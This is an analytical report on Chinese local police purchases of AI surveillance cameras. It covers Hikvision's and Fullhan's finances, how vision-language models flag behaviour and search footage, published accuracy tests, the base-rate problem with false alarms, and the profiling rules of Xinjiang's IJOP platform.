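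Some of the spending also goes to replacing outdated equipment. The Changning branch had to replace its cloud platform because Huawei stopped supporting the old version at the end of 2025 and the police could no longer expand it. A person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that many cameras from the mid-2010s need replacing after years of heat and humidity. Some authorities keep their old cameras and install "AI PCs", local servers that run the analysis the cameras cannot. Industry executives said police in Hangzhou have already done this and that it saved a lot of time, though the executives have an interest in saying so.

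Police also order cameras for uses other than watching the streets. In May 2026, police in Yuzhou, a city in Henan, sought to equip the vehicle registration office with 160 ordinary indoor-style dome cameras and some units that capture faces and personal attributes. Another part of the same tender was for the armed police unit at a new detention centre.

Olcott's inference therefore holds up fairly well for the central systems, where police are extending platforms they already have. The evidence is more mixed for street cameras, because towns are still ordering them, including many without advanced recognition. Most of these examples come from Shanghai, which has more money than most places and had a large network to build on. A poor county with few working cameras might have to buy nearly everything.

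### What the purchases might add up to

Yaodu's budget is about 5,100 yuan per camera, including software, but the camera itself may account for much less. In Changzhou's 15.88 million yuan contract, cameras and other roadside equipment made up 28 per cent of the price. A video-sharing platform cost almost as much, and 22 per cent went on connecting other organisations' cameras. That contract was well above the top of the Financial Times range, although it covered a whole city and predates the 2024 order.

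Anting's budget is nearly 6,000 yuan per camera for five months. At that rate, a full year would cost about 14,300 yuan, almost three times Yaodu's figure. But Anting's contractor has to provide poles, fibre, power, a machine room and at least 20 staff. Yaodu may already have had some of these or paid for them separately, so the two figures aren't enough to judge which town got the better price.

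If each of China's roughly 2,800 county-level units spent between 1 million and 10 million yuan, the total would be 2.8 billion to 28 billion yuan. That is about 1 to 9 per cent of the estimated 300 billion yuan for the first generation, which averaged about 107 million yuan per unit. These totals illustrate the possible scale but are not an estimate, because many counties may buy nothing and the range comes from 12 tenders that are not a random sample.

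It also treats one tender as a district's whole spending, which is clearly wrong in Jiading. The Anting, Huating and district police budgets total 12.3 million yuan, and Jiading has other towns. A project can also be split across several tenders. The airport police's 1.84 million yuan and the City's Eye list covered only hardware. If every county-level unit spent as much as those three Jiading buyers, the total would be about 34 billion yuan, though few could afford to.

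Even that is only a ninth of the cost of the first network. But the 300 billion yuan for that network covered hardware and installation over several years, while much of Jiading's money goes on leases and maintenance that it will have to pay for again. Nine years of spending at that level would exceed the cost of the original network. Anting's contract runs out on 31 December 2026, and the town will need another to keep its cameras running.

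## Who pays, who sells and why spending is limited

Anting will have to find that money in the same local budget that covers police wages, schools and debt, all of which are much harder to postpone than new cameras. Many county and city governments used to rely on selling land to developers, but that income has shrunk since the property market slumped in 2021. They also borrowed heavily for roads and other construction, often through companies they set up for the purpose, and still have to service those debts. Transfers from Beijing cover part of the shortfall, but much of that money is earmarked.

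Even in Shenzhen, a rich city, the cable television operator Topway Video (2026) told investors in its half-year report that government and corporate projects were becoming harder to win. It blamed the economy, weaker demand and a shortage of sales leads, but did not single out police work. Dolphin Research, which writes commentary for investors, noted that Hikvision's government-related business was still shrinking in the first half of 2025 despite support from special government bonds.

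### Late payments and the Xinjiang contracts

Some local governments have already bought more than they can pay for. Olcott reports that customers with tight budgets have paid late or not at all under existing contracts, but gives no total for the arrears. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists "slowed payments and increased bad debts" among the company's risks, though this warning covers all its customers, including private firms.

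A supplier takes the most financial risk under a long contract, because it may pay for equipment and installation upfront and wait years to recover the cost. Hikvision had five long contracts with local governments in Xinjiang. They began in 2017 and included at least ten years of maintenance, but the company announced in December 2024 that it had ended them, according to Reuters (2024). The subsidiaries that held the contracts were named after Urumqi, the regional capital, and the counties of Luopu, Moyu, Pishan and Yutian. The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* cites a 2022 investigation by IPVM, a surveillance trade publication, which found that Hikvision had agreed with police to install and operate systems for re-education camps in Moyu, Pishan and Yutian.

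One person with direct knowledge told Olcott that payment problems had triggered the exit. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* says instead that Hikvision was presumably trying to avoid further sanctions from Donald Trump, who was about to return to office. The United States had put the five subsidiaries on its trade blacklist in March 2023. Orange Wang reported in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that the Commerce Department confirmed at the time that protecting human rights was now a ground for listing a company.

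Hikvision left a month after Trump's election, which fits the sanctions explanation fairly well. But unpaid bills could also have contributed, since a company has little reason to put up with sanctions for customers who do not pay. The payment explanation rests on a single unnamed source. If it is correct, some governments in the region with the most intense surveillance in China could not keep up with their bills, and high political priority does not guarantee that suppliers get paid. The cameras may well have kept running after Hikvision left, because the local governments could hire someone else to maintain them.

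### New cameras or AI PCs

A Hikvision salesperson told Olcott that AI cameras cost up to three times as much as older models. At three times the price, a town that could afford to replace all its cameras with older models could replace only a third with AI cameras.

The cheaper option is to keep the cameras and replace the servers behind them with AI PCs. Each one can analyse video from a group of cameras, so the town doesn't have to buy a new chip for every pole and send workers up to install it. The town also pays less for cloud computing. New AI cameras cut that bill too, and they reduce the amount of video that has to be sent from the street.

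An AI PC cannot recover detail that an old camera never captured. If a lens has clouded over after ten years, or a face is only 40 pixels wide, better software will help only a little. The PC can also process a limited amount of video at once, and if it breaks down, every camera attached to it loses its analysis. But when better software comes out, a police force can upgrade one PC much more easily than a hundred cameras.

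Hikvision sells a related product, a recorder that finds footage from a written description. *海康，被AI改写* (2026), an admiring account of the company's AI products by the technology outlet TMTPost, reports that Hikvision shipped more than 100,000 of these recorders in the first year, about half of them abroad. They install like its earlier recorders, so customers can keep the rest of their system. The sales suggest that customers like to add AI while keeping their existing cameras, but the figure includes purchases by businesses as well as police.

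The case for new cameras is stronger where no cameras or poles are installed yet. TMTPost reports that Hikvision's newest models can detect a person approaching a perimeter at 60 to 80 metres, up from 30, so one camera can cover ground that used to need two or three. If a new camera costs three times as much as an ordinary one and replaces three of them, the buyer spends the same on cameras and saves the cost of two poles with their power and cabling. A town that already has poles saves much less. The savings also apply only to detecting that someone is there, since recognising a face takes a much closer view.

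Buyers can also mix the two approaches, as Anting did. Hikvision sells its on-device models in four tiers, and the lowest mainly detects people, vehicles and animals. A town can put a few expensive cameras at a station entrance and use an AI PC to analyze footage from the old cameras on side streets. It will still have to replace the old cameras when they fail, so the AI PC only postpones part of the cost of new ones.

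### Makers, distributors and chips

Hikvision competes for this business with Dahua, Uniview and Huawei, among others. In April 2026 Hikvision had a market value of about 304 billion yuan and Dahua 63 billion, according to *看好主业复苏和 AI 开启新成长曲线* (Huang, Chen and Yu, 2026), an investor note from the broker Huatai Securities.

The state is on both sides of many of these sales. Hikvision's summary of its 2025 results (2026) shows that three bodies belonging to the state-owned conglomerate China Electronics Technology Group together hold about 42 per cent of the company. Hikvision also bought 2.3 billion yuan of materials and services from the group's institutes and subsidiaries in 2025. When a county pays late for Hikvision cameras, another part of the state bears some of the loss.

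Hikvision often leaves the bidding to distributors, as in the tenders that Olcott reviewed. The distributor buys the equipment from Hikvision, adds installation and other services, and signs the contract with the police. If the police pay late, the distributor is usually the first to run short of cash. Hikvision may be affected later if the distributor pays it late or orders less. The arrangement also makes Hikvision less directly involved in how its cameras are used. According to The China Project, Hikvision has said that it did not know where and how its products were sold or used, but that claim was hard to maintain in Xinjiang, where its own subsidiaries held the contracts.

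The chips in the new cameras turn raw image data into a form that software can analyse on the device. Hikvision gets them from Shanghai Fullhan Microelectronics, according to a person with direct knowledge who spoke to Olcott. Hikvision has good reason to buy from a Chinese supplier, because the US put it on its Entity List in 2019, which means that American firms need a licence to sell it technology. More than two years later, The China Project reported that Hikvision's cameras still contained chips from Nvidia, an American company.

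Export controls probably do less damage to cameras than to data centres. The strictest US rules target the powerful chips used to train and run large AI models, and a camera needs only a small fraction of that computing power. Police platforms that run larger models on central servers are more exposed, though Huawei, also on the Entity List, makes its own AI chips for such servers. Hikvision still lists technology restrictions and export controls among its risks, and a Chinese chip designer can depend on foreign software or manufacturing equipment.

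### Whether the upgrade shows in company results

Heavy local government spending on AI surveillance should show up in the revenue of Hikvision's Public Service Business Group (PBG), which sells to the police and other public bodies in China. The division's revenue fell by 12 per cent in 2024 and by another 4 per cent in 2025, to 12.9 billion yuan, according to *观澜大模型加速落地，高回报凸显投资价值* (2026), a broker's note on the annual results. *以利润为经营核心，创新业务占比提升* (2025), a note on the half-year results, puts the fall in the first half of 2025 at 2.1 per cent, which implies that revenue fell faster in the second half, by about 5.6 per cent.

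| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision, total revenue | 92.50bn yuan (2024) | 92.51bn yuan (2025) | 0.01% |
| Hikvision, PBG revenue | 13.47bn yuan (2024) | 12.91bn yuan (2025) | −4.1% |
| Hikvision, receivables | 37.9bn yuan (end of 2024) | 29.8bn yuan (end of 2025) | −21% |
| Hikvision, total revenue | 18.53bn yuan (Q1 2025) | 20.72bn yuan (Q1 2026) | +11.8% |
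| Fullhan, total revenue | 0.69bn yuan (first half of 2025) | 1.46bn yuan (first half of 2026) | +112.7% |

Some sales through distributors may be booked in other divisions, such as the one for small and medium-sized businesses, which relies on distributors. But that division's revenue fell by 26 per cent in 2025, partly because Hikvision was letting distributors run down their stocks. Other markets have kept the company's overall revenue steady. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records that overseas sales and newer businesses such as robotics together overtook its three main domestic divisions for the first time in 2024.

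The 2025 results count against a large nationwide upgrade that year but are compatible with a modest one. The illustrative national total is 2.8 billion to 28 billion yuan. If cameras and other roadside equipment took the same share of it as in Changzhou's contract, manufacturers would receive roughly 0.8 billion to 7.8 billion yuan. The lower sum is about 6 per cent of PBG's revenue, and a decline in other government work could easily mask it, especially as Hikvision would have to share it with rivals. The higher sum is about 60 per cent of PBG's revenue and would be hard to miss.

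AI may also raise Hikvision's profits without raising what governments spend. Huang and colleagues report that the company expects gross margins on its AI products to be higher by between a few percentage points and more than ten. Group profit rose by 18.5 per cent in 2025 while revenue was flat. *利润超预期，报表充分体现高质量增长* (2025), another broker's note, explains that this was partly because Hikvision turned away low-margin orders after it began to judge managers on profit instead of revenue.

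That policy also makes it harder to interpret the fall in Hikvision's receivables, the money customers owe for goods and services already delivered. Receivables fell from about 150 days of sales at the end of 2024 to about 118 a year later, and fell again in the first quarter of 2026, to 27.4 billion yuan. Hikvision is collecting its money faster overall, and its operating cash flow nearly doubled in 2025. But the totals do not separate police forces from factories or foreign customers. Receivables would fall if local governments had started to pay on time, but also if Hikvision had stopped selling to the ones that didn't.

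Fullhan's results look much more like a boom. Its half-year summary (2026) shows revenue more than doubling and profit rising from 23 million to 350 million yuan. Olcott links this growth to the surveillance upgrade, but the summary gives no cause, and other explanations are at least as plausible for part of the growth. Rockchip, another Chinese designer of chips for AI devices, increased its revenue by 41 per cent in the same period, according to Deep News' *Endpoint AI SoC Leader Posts Over 60% Net Profit Surge* (2026), so demand was strong well beyond police cameras. Memory and other components were also becoming more expensive, and Huang and colleagues note that Hikvision responded by holding larger stocks of materials. Some of Fullhan's chips may have been stockpiled, and others may have gone into cameras for export.

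### The forecast of rapid growth

A person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that they expected government investment to increase rapidly. Someone in that position is likely to gain from the forecast, because expected growth helps to sell both cameras and shares. Brokers are not neutral either. Huang and colleagues recommend buying Hikvision's shares, and they disclose in their note that Huatai's Hong Kong arm or its affiliates own at least 1 per cent of the company.

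Some evidence supports the insider's view. Many cameras are wearing out, and all three of Hikvision's domestic divisions, including PBG, grew in the first quarter of 2026. Hikvision (2026) reported that total revenue grew by nearly 12 per cent that quarter, the fastest rate in two years. But it had raised some prices to cover the cost of components, so not all of the increase came from selling more equipment.

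Hikvision's own plans were more restrained than the insider's forecast. Management told investors to expect revenue growth in the high single digits for 2026, so it was evidently not counting on PBG's sales doubling that year. PBG brings in about 14 per cent of revenue, and doubling its sales would push the company's growth above that target unless other businesses shrank.

Slower growth seems more likely while local budgets remain tight. Towns would replace cameras as they fail and use AI PCs to put off replacing the rest. A surge would show up as several quarters of rising PBG revenue. If receivables also jumped, local governments would probably again be ordering equipment they could not yet pay for.

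## How the new cameras analyse behaviour and search footage

Whether a town buys AI cameras or connects an AI PC to its old ones, the equipment checks live video for events that should trigger an alert and makes recorded video searchable. Hikvision's products do both with Guanlan, a family of large AI models that the company launched in 2023. Guanlan also includes models for X-ray scanners and fibre-optic sensors, but street cameras need the ones for images and text.

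### From image to alert

In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Hikvision demonstrated a camera that takes written instructions. One instruction was to raise the alarm if anyone was swimming in a reservoir. The Securities Times (证券时报) reports that the camera instantly picked out its target and set off a light and a siren (*海康威视观澜大模型体系亮相WAIC 加速AI落地物理世界*, 2026).

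The sensor captures an image, the chip prepares it, and the model produces an output. In older systems, the output is usually a set of labels, such as "person" or "car", each with a position and a score. A vision-language model can instead output an answer to a question about the whole scene, and it can also turn the image into a list of numbers for later searches. Software compares the output with a rule, which may be a line drawn across the picture, a time limit or a written instruction. If the output meets the rule, the system sends an alert to the control room. An operator looks at the image and decides whether to ignore the alert, keep watching or send someone.

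The camera in Shanghai did all the analysis itself. TMTPost reports that it ran a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on hardware capable of 26 trillion operations a second. A year earlier, Hikvision's on-camera model had 0.3 billion parameters.

By a rough calculation, the chip could run a 2-billion-parameter model on at most 13 pictures a second. The model needs about 4 billion operations for each token, the small unit into which it divides images and text, so a picture that becomes 500 tokens would take 2 trillion operations. The real number of pictures will be lower because the chip also has to fetch parameters from memory. Video commonly runs at 25 pictures a second, so the large model probably analyses only a sample of them. That is enough to detect a crowd that builds up over ten minutes, but it may miss a punch.

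Local analysis avoids the delays of the older network and works where the connection is too slow to carry video to a data centre. Police may still want the full recording, which requires storage and cables.

To save computing power, Hikvision also uses a small model for a first screening and a large one to examine what the small one picks out. *热度褪去！大模型落地安防一年，真实行业现状远超想象* (2026), a less enthusiastic trade article on the website RFID World, argues that small models still do nearly all the front-line recognition in the security industry. It says they respond within milliseconds and are better at fine detail, while large models use too much memory bandwidth and sometimes report things that are not in the picture. According to the article, the industry's own large models have a few hundred million parameters and only recheck the small models' results.

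Most alerts from the current upgrade probably still start with a small, specialised detector, since the two accounts agree on the division of labour. The article is an unsigned reprint and appeared just before Hikvision showed its 2-billion-parameter camera, but a product at a trade fair is weak evidence of what is already installed on the streets.

### One label or a written instruction

A traditional detector recognises only what its developers trained it to recognise. To add a new category, such as "helmet", they had to collect and label several thousand pictures and spend about half a year adjusting the software, according to TMTPost. Hikvision says its large models have cut the data needed by 90 per cent and the training time to a month.

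Separate labels also don't show how people and objects relate to each other. Sun Ke, a Hikvision product manager, gave TMTPost the example of someone working at height. The older software could detect a person, a helmet and a safety belt, but not whether the belt was attached correctly. A vision-language model can distinguish a hook fixed above the worker, which is safe, from one fixed below. On a street, the same ability could help tell a hug from a fight, since both scenes would get the same labels.

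Users can also change the task without training a new model. Hikvision's *Guanlan AI Applications* (2026), a press release from September, describes an assistant that accepts commands such as "Alert me when the passageway is blocked" and attaches a written summary to each alarm. A police station could create a new behaviour alert in a minute, but testing it would take much longer because small changes in wording can have a large effect.

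*Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a model the same size as Hikvision's. Given a short instruction to sort surveillance clips into normal and abnormal, the model detected 34 per cent of the abnormal clips. This fell to 11 per cent when the prompt included a definition of the task, and to less than 1 per cent when examples were added. After fine-tuning (further training) on 1,610 labelled clips, the model detected between 83 and 91 per cent with the same three prompts.

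Fine-tuning thus made the model more accurate and less sensitive to wording. Hikvision has presumably done something similar for common tasks such as detecting intruders. But an officer who types in an unusual request cannot count on the same reliability. If the camera sends no alert, there may have been nothing to detect, or the model may have processed the request incorrectly.

### Searching for a woman in a red hat

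Hikvision's *Network Video Recorders* page describes how the company's search tools developed. Users first drew a box around part of the picture to find objects that had been there. Later they could click on an object to find it elsewhere, and now they can type a description. The text version, called AcuSeek in English, came out in June 2025. Olcott gives "a woman wearing a red hat" as an example query.

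To answer a search query, the system has to compare words with pictures. Hikvision says its models "align images and text within a shared vector space". A vector is a list of numbers, and in a shared space the lists for pictures and phrases have the same length and can be compared. Developers usually train such a model on a huge number of captioned pictures. Training moves each picture's vector closer to the vector for its own caption and further from those of other captions.

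Most of the work happens before anyone searches. As video comes in, the system stores a vector for each person or scene, along with the time and the camera. When an officer types the query, the model turns it into a vector too, and the software calculates its similarity to each stored one. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, q and v:

similarity = (q · v) / (|q| × |v|)

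The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so that only their direction affects the answer. If the numbers are all positive, the answer lies between 0 and 1, and a higher one means a closer match.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, few with an obvious meaning. But suppose each had only three, for "woman", "red" and "hat". The query would be (1, 1, 1), and these invented snapshots would rank as follows.

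| Snapshot | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in a red hat | (0.9, 0.8, 0.9) | 1.00 |
| Woman in a red coat, no hat | (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.86 |
| Man in a black hat | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.70 |

The officer sees the best matches first. But a woman in a red coat and a black hat might also have the vector (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) and score 1.00, because the three numbers stand for a woman, something red and a hat, but not for which item is red. Real models are better than this toy example at linking the colour to the right item, but they still make such mistakes. A ranking also always has a first result, even if no woman in a red hat passed any camera.

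The search is fast because the comparisons are simple. Beihai's police wanted to process 24.5 million biometric images a day. If each had a vector of 500 numbers, checking a query against a day's images would take about 12 billion multiplications, which a modern server can do in about a second. This supports Hikvision's claim that searches which took 45 minutes of manual review now take seconds. TMTPost reports that police can find a missing person in as little as ten seconds with a query such as "person in a red jacket with a black backpack". Traffic police in Jiangxi looked for illegal school buses by typing "yellow van, several children".

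Police searching with a fixed list of attributes, like the one Anting ordered, could find the red jacket but probably not the van full of children. Free text lets them search for combinations that nobody thought of when the system was bought. Hikvision sells text search in four versions, from small businesses to large projects. About half of the 100,000-odd units it shipped in the first year stayed in China.

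Hikvision is extending its search from finding pictures to following people. The company said in a September press release that an operator can ask "Where did the man in the blue shirt go?" and get a route pieced together from video, door records and number plates. One mistaken match could make the route follow a different man in a blue shirt. An officer can check each picture along the route, but has to remember to do so, because the line on the map doesn't show which points are less certain.

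### Recognition and prediction

Text search helps police after an incident, while behaviour alerts are supposed to help them earlier. The table shows how software typically detects the four behaviours on Olcott's list.

| Behaviour | What the software measures | Prediction or recognition | Harmless case that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd forming | Number of people in an area and how fast it is rising | Recognises a gathering; can project its size a few minutes ahead | Passengers leaving a station |
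| Erratic driving | A vehicle's speed and path compared with the lane | Recognises driving already under way | A driver avoiding a pothole |
| Unauthorised entry | Whether someone crosses a line or enters a zone | Recognises an entry under way | A cleaner arriving early |
| Lingering by a bridge | How long someone stays in one place | Recognises the wait; treats it as a sign of possible suicide | Someone waiting for a friend |

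Some of this technology is old. Hikvision's first algorithm team, formed in 2006, worked on detecting when a vehicle had crossed a line. In July 2025, the company launched traffic cameras whose large models were meant to detect incidents more accurately and with fewer false alarms (Hikvision, 2025).

For the bridge alert, the software may do little more than time how long a person stays. Whoever set the limit made the forecast by deciding that ten minutes on a bridge is a warning sign. The system will miss a person who jumps after two minutes. Lowering the limit to one minute would catch more people at risk, but it would also flag people who stop to take a photograph.

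Researchers treat prediction as a separate and harder problem. *From Video Anomaly Detection to Prediction* (Gao, Leng and Tan, 2024) distinguishes detecting an abnormal event that has occurred from predicting one that has not. Its system learns what normal scenes look like and estimates whether the next frame will depart from them. In the paper's example, the system judges frame 175 when the latest available frame is 174, which at 25 frames a second gives a warning of one twenty-fifth of a second. The paper also describes a version that predicts several frames ahead, but leaves prediction over longer periods to future work.

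Gao and colleagues support their case with a finding that human behaviour is potentially 93 per cent predictable, but the study they cite was about where people go. Most people travel between the same few places, so a computer can often guess where someone will be tomorrow morning. This does not show that a camera can tell which person at a bus stop is about to attack someone. An attacker may look like everybody else until a few seconds before the attack, in which case even a better model could not identify them from the footage any earlier.

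### How accurate the systems are

Hikvision's published accuracy figures mostly measure reductions in false alarms. The company claims to have cut them by 90 per cent at perimeters, where animals, weather and moving plants set off older systems, and by 70 to 90 per cent in other specialised uses. The Securities Times reports that the false-alarm rate at one steel plant fell by 99.45 per cent.

The claims leave out the starting number, so a 90 per cent reduction could mean going from 1,000 false alarms a day to 100, or from ten to one. They also leave out how many real events the new systems miss, which matters because a supplier can always reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive. Detection is also easier in a steel plant, because the rules about helmets and reflective jackets are clear and the same tasks recur every day.

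None of the independent tests below used Hikvision's own models, but they show what similar technology can do. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) built a system much like the one above. It took one frame a second from real surveillance footage, asked a vision-language model whether the frame showed a particular crime, and saved the strongest positive answers for an officer to review. They tested four general-purpose models without extra training and compared the answers with human judgements of 5,909 frames.

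The table gives their results and those of Borodin and colleagues. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flagged. For the two InternVL3 rows, it is estimated from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Model | Parameters | Real cases found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavasin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 25% | 6.4% |
| Cavasin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 41% | 17.8% |
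| Cavasin and colleagues | DeepSeek-VL | 7 billion | 78% | 55.0% |
| Cavasin and colleagues | InstructBLIP | 7 billion | 95% | 82.0% |
| Borodin and colleagues | InternVL3, untuned | 2 billion | 34% | 6–8% |
| Borodin and colleagues | InternVL3, fine-tuned | 2 billion | 86% | 1–2% |

The untuned models either missed most crimes or flagged far too much. InstructBLIP caught nearly every crime because it flagged nearly every clip. Fine-tuning gave much better results, but Borodin and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of footage. About half of their test clips were abnormal, whereas footage of a real street is almost always normal.

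The harmless frames in the human-checked test were unusually hard to classify because they came from videos of crimes, and a frame from just before a robbery can look a lot like the robbery. When Cavasin and colleagues ran the models on 50 ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL flagged only about 0.07 per cent of frames. At that rate, a camera sampled once a second, or 86,400 times a day, would produce about 60 wrongly flagged frames a day for each crime it was set to detect. Software could reduce that number by merging neighbouring frames into one alert.

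Fights are easier to recognise than many crimes. In *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on videos of fights and ordinary scenes. The models were right 82 to 86 per cent of the time, with false-alarm rates from 8.5 to 24.5 per cent. The researchers, one of whom works at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, concluded that such models were promising for simple tasks but not yet reliable enough for complex surveillance without human supervision.

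Detectors can also lose accuracy when they are moved to a new location. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built simple detectors that learned what was normal in one set of videos and flagged anything unusual. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a detector scored a random abnormal frame higher than a random normal one, so guessing would get 0.5. The detectors averaged 0.704 on footage from the collection they had learned from and 0.499 on footage from elsewhere.

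Rashidi's detectors typically produced about 32,000 false alarms an hour when set to catch 90 per cent of abnormal frames. Each frame was counted separately, at ten frames a second, so an operator would not receive 32,000 separate messages. The detectors were deliberately basic, and Hikvision's should do better. But a town's cameras have different backgrounds, angles and lighting, so good results on one street may not carry over to the next. Rashidi points out that "abnormal" in these collections often just means rare, such as a bicycle on a footpath.

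Field trials are rarer than laboratory tests. France tested video analysis software around the 2024 Paris Olympics. The French Senate (2025) found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, although the users, including the Paris police and the railway company SNCF, all praised it. A report on the trial, published by the French government's information site Vie publique, calls calibration "crucial" to how well the system worked. Chinese towns will also have to calibrate their systems, but Anting's tender gave its contractor no marks for doing this well.

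### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the event is rare enough. Let s be the share of real cases that the system detects, f the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and p the share of all cases that are real. The proportion of alerts that are real is then:

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In this example, a town has 175 cameras, the number Yaodu ordered, and the other figures are invented. Each camera records 1,000 people passing a day, for a total of 175,000 passages, one of them by a dangerous person. The system detects 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it produces 0.9 true alerts and about 175 false ones, so about one alert in 195 is real.

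A lower false-alarm rate changes the result a great deal.

| False-alarm rate (f) | False alarms a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,750 | 0.9 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 175 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 17.5 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 1.75 | 0.9 | 34% |

If Hikvision's claimed 90 per cent cut in false alarms applied here, it would move the town from the second row to the third. The 99.45 per cent cut reported at the steel plant would leave about one false alarm a day, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. Detecting every dangerous person instead of 90 per cent would make much less difference. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.51 to 0.57 per cent.

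The frequency of the event matters just as much. If the same system looked for illegal parking, and 1,000 of 175,000 vehicles were parked illegally, it would produce 900 true alerts and 174 false ones, so 84 per cent of the alerts would be real. A police force pleased with its parking alerts might therefore wrongly expect the software to work as well for attacks on strangers.

Hikvision's combination of small and large models is a sensible way to reduce false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless people and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01 per cent. In practice, a shadow or blurred image may well cause both models to make the same mistake. Each stage also misses some real cases. If each model independently detects 95 per cent of them, the combination detects about 90 per cent.

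Whether 175 false alarms a day are tolerable depends on what the police do with them. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check each image, a day's alerts would take about an hour and a half, which one town could manage. At one false alarm per camera per day, the 9,322 cameras Beihai wants to connect would require about 78 hours of checking a day. Operators with that many alerts are likely to start dismissing them without checking them properly. If officers in the smaller town instead stopped everyone the system flagged, they would stop about 194 harmless people for each dangerous one.

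## How police turn records into predictions about people

A behaviour alert concerns what somebody is doing in front of a camera. To predict who might cause trouble next month, police need other records, such as where people travel, whom they call and what their neighbours say about them. Software can combine these records into a profile and rate it, and an officer then visits, questions or arrests the person. Police in Xinjiang were running a system like this by 2017, and leaked documents describe much of how it worked. There is less evidence about newer systems, and most of it shows what police have ordered or what companies have tried to build.

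### How a profile is built

In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security told police forces to pool their data in provincial "Police Clouds", which would form the basis of a national database. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Police Big Data Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017), police already routinely collected people's addresses, family relations, religious affiliations and birth control methods. The clouds were to combine this information with hotel, flight and train records, biometrics and camera footage.

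Software can join two records only if they have something in common. In China this is usually the national identity number, which people need to buy anything from a SIM card to a ticket for stand-up comedy, as Vivian Wang reported in *China's security state sells an AI dream* (2025) for the New York Times. Video contains no identity number, so the system first has to match a face to a photograph on file or a number plate to a registered owner. Some people, such as foreigners, have no Chinese identity number, so the 2018 police handbook that NetAskari examined gives a method for computing a single code for each person from several identifiers, which could be a passport number and a phone number.

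Once the records share a key, the software can also look for connections between people. If two passengers sit next to each other on three train journeys, it can record a link between them. Engineers call the resulting network of people, places and events a knowledge graph. NetAskari's *Tracking China's mass surveillance capabilities via abandoned online dashboards* describes a 2019 patent from a subsidiary of the electronics company Hisense for a system that would infer relationships from shared homes, shared journeys, phone calls, vehicles and criminal cases. A wrong face match could link a person to a stranger's friends.

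The system then has to rate the profile. The simplest way is a rule, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate". Another is to give each warning sign a number of points and add them up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the sign applies to the person and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the weight, or number of points, for that sign. Suppose a trip abroad adds two points, a relative in custody adds three, and switching off a phone for a week adds one. A person with all three signs would score six, and police might decide to visit everyone above four. If officials choose the weights, the score reflects what they already find suspicious. A trained model's weights come from old cases, so its score reflects whom the police caught or pursued in the past.

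### The Xinjiang platform from 2016 to 2019

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) was one of the main surveillance systems in a campaign against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. By credible estimates, the authorities held up to a million people in "political education" camps. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, the state conglomerate that part-owns Hikvision, supplied the platform. Hikvision won a contract in 2017 to provide equipment for the IJOP.

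Officials used a phone app to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to analyze its code. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports the findings, which concern a version from November 2017. The researchers could see what the app prompted officials to collect and check. They had no password and never connected to the servers, so they could not see how the central system made its calculations.

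The platform drew on street cameras, checkpoints, parcel deliveries and the entry systems of housing estates and schools. It also used "wifi sniffers", devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials entered much of the rest by hand, often during home visits. The app had fields for a person's height, blood type, religion, bank account, relatives and car colour. It also listed 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, people who had more children than the rules allowed, and people who seldom used their front door.

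When a record broke a rule, the central system sent an "investigative mission" to an official's phone. The table lists some of the rules and the questions officials had to answer.

| Record | What prompted a check | What the official had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity card swiped at a petrol station | The person buying fuel was not the car's registered owner | Whether the car was borrowed, rented or sold |
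| Electricity meter | Unusually high use | Whether the household had new appliances, building work or tools with no ordinary domestic use |
| Phone location | The phone dropped out of the system | Why it had disappeared |
| Travel abroad | The person had stayed away "too long" | Where they went, why, and whom they knew there |
| Relative's phone account | The relative had a new number | Why the relative needed it |

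The official questioned the person or a relative, and for some missions searched the phone. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype. The official then filled in a form and stated whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further police investigation. The app scored officials on how well they completed these tasks, so they had a reason to keep up.

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules and might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, but it could not establish whether the central system used anything more advanced. The people who chose the rules decided which signs predicted a future threat, such as a high electricity bill or a missing phone. Most of the signs had no clear connection with terrorism.

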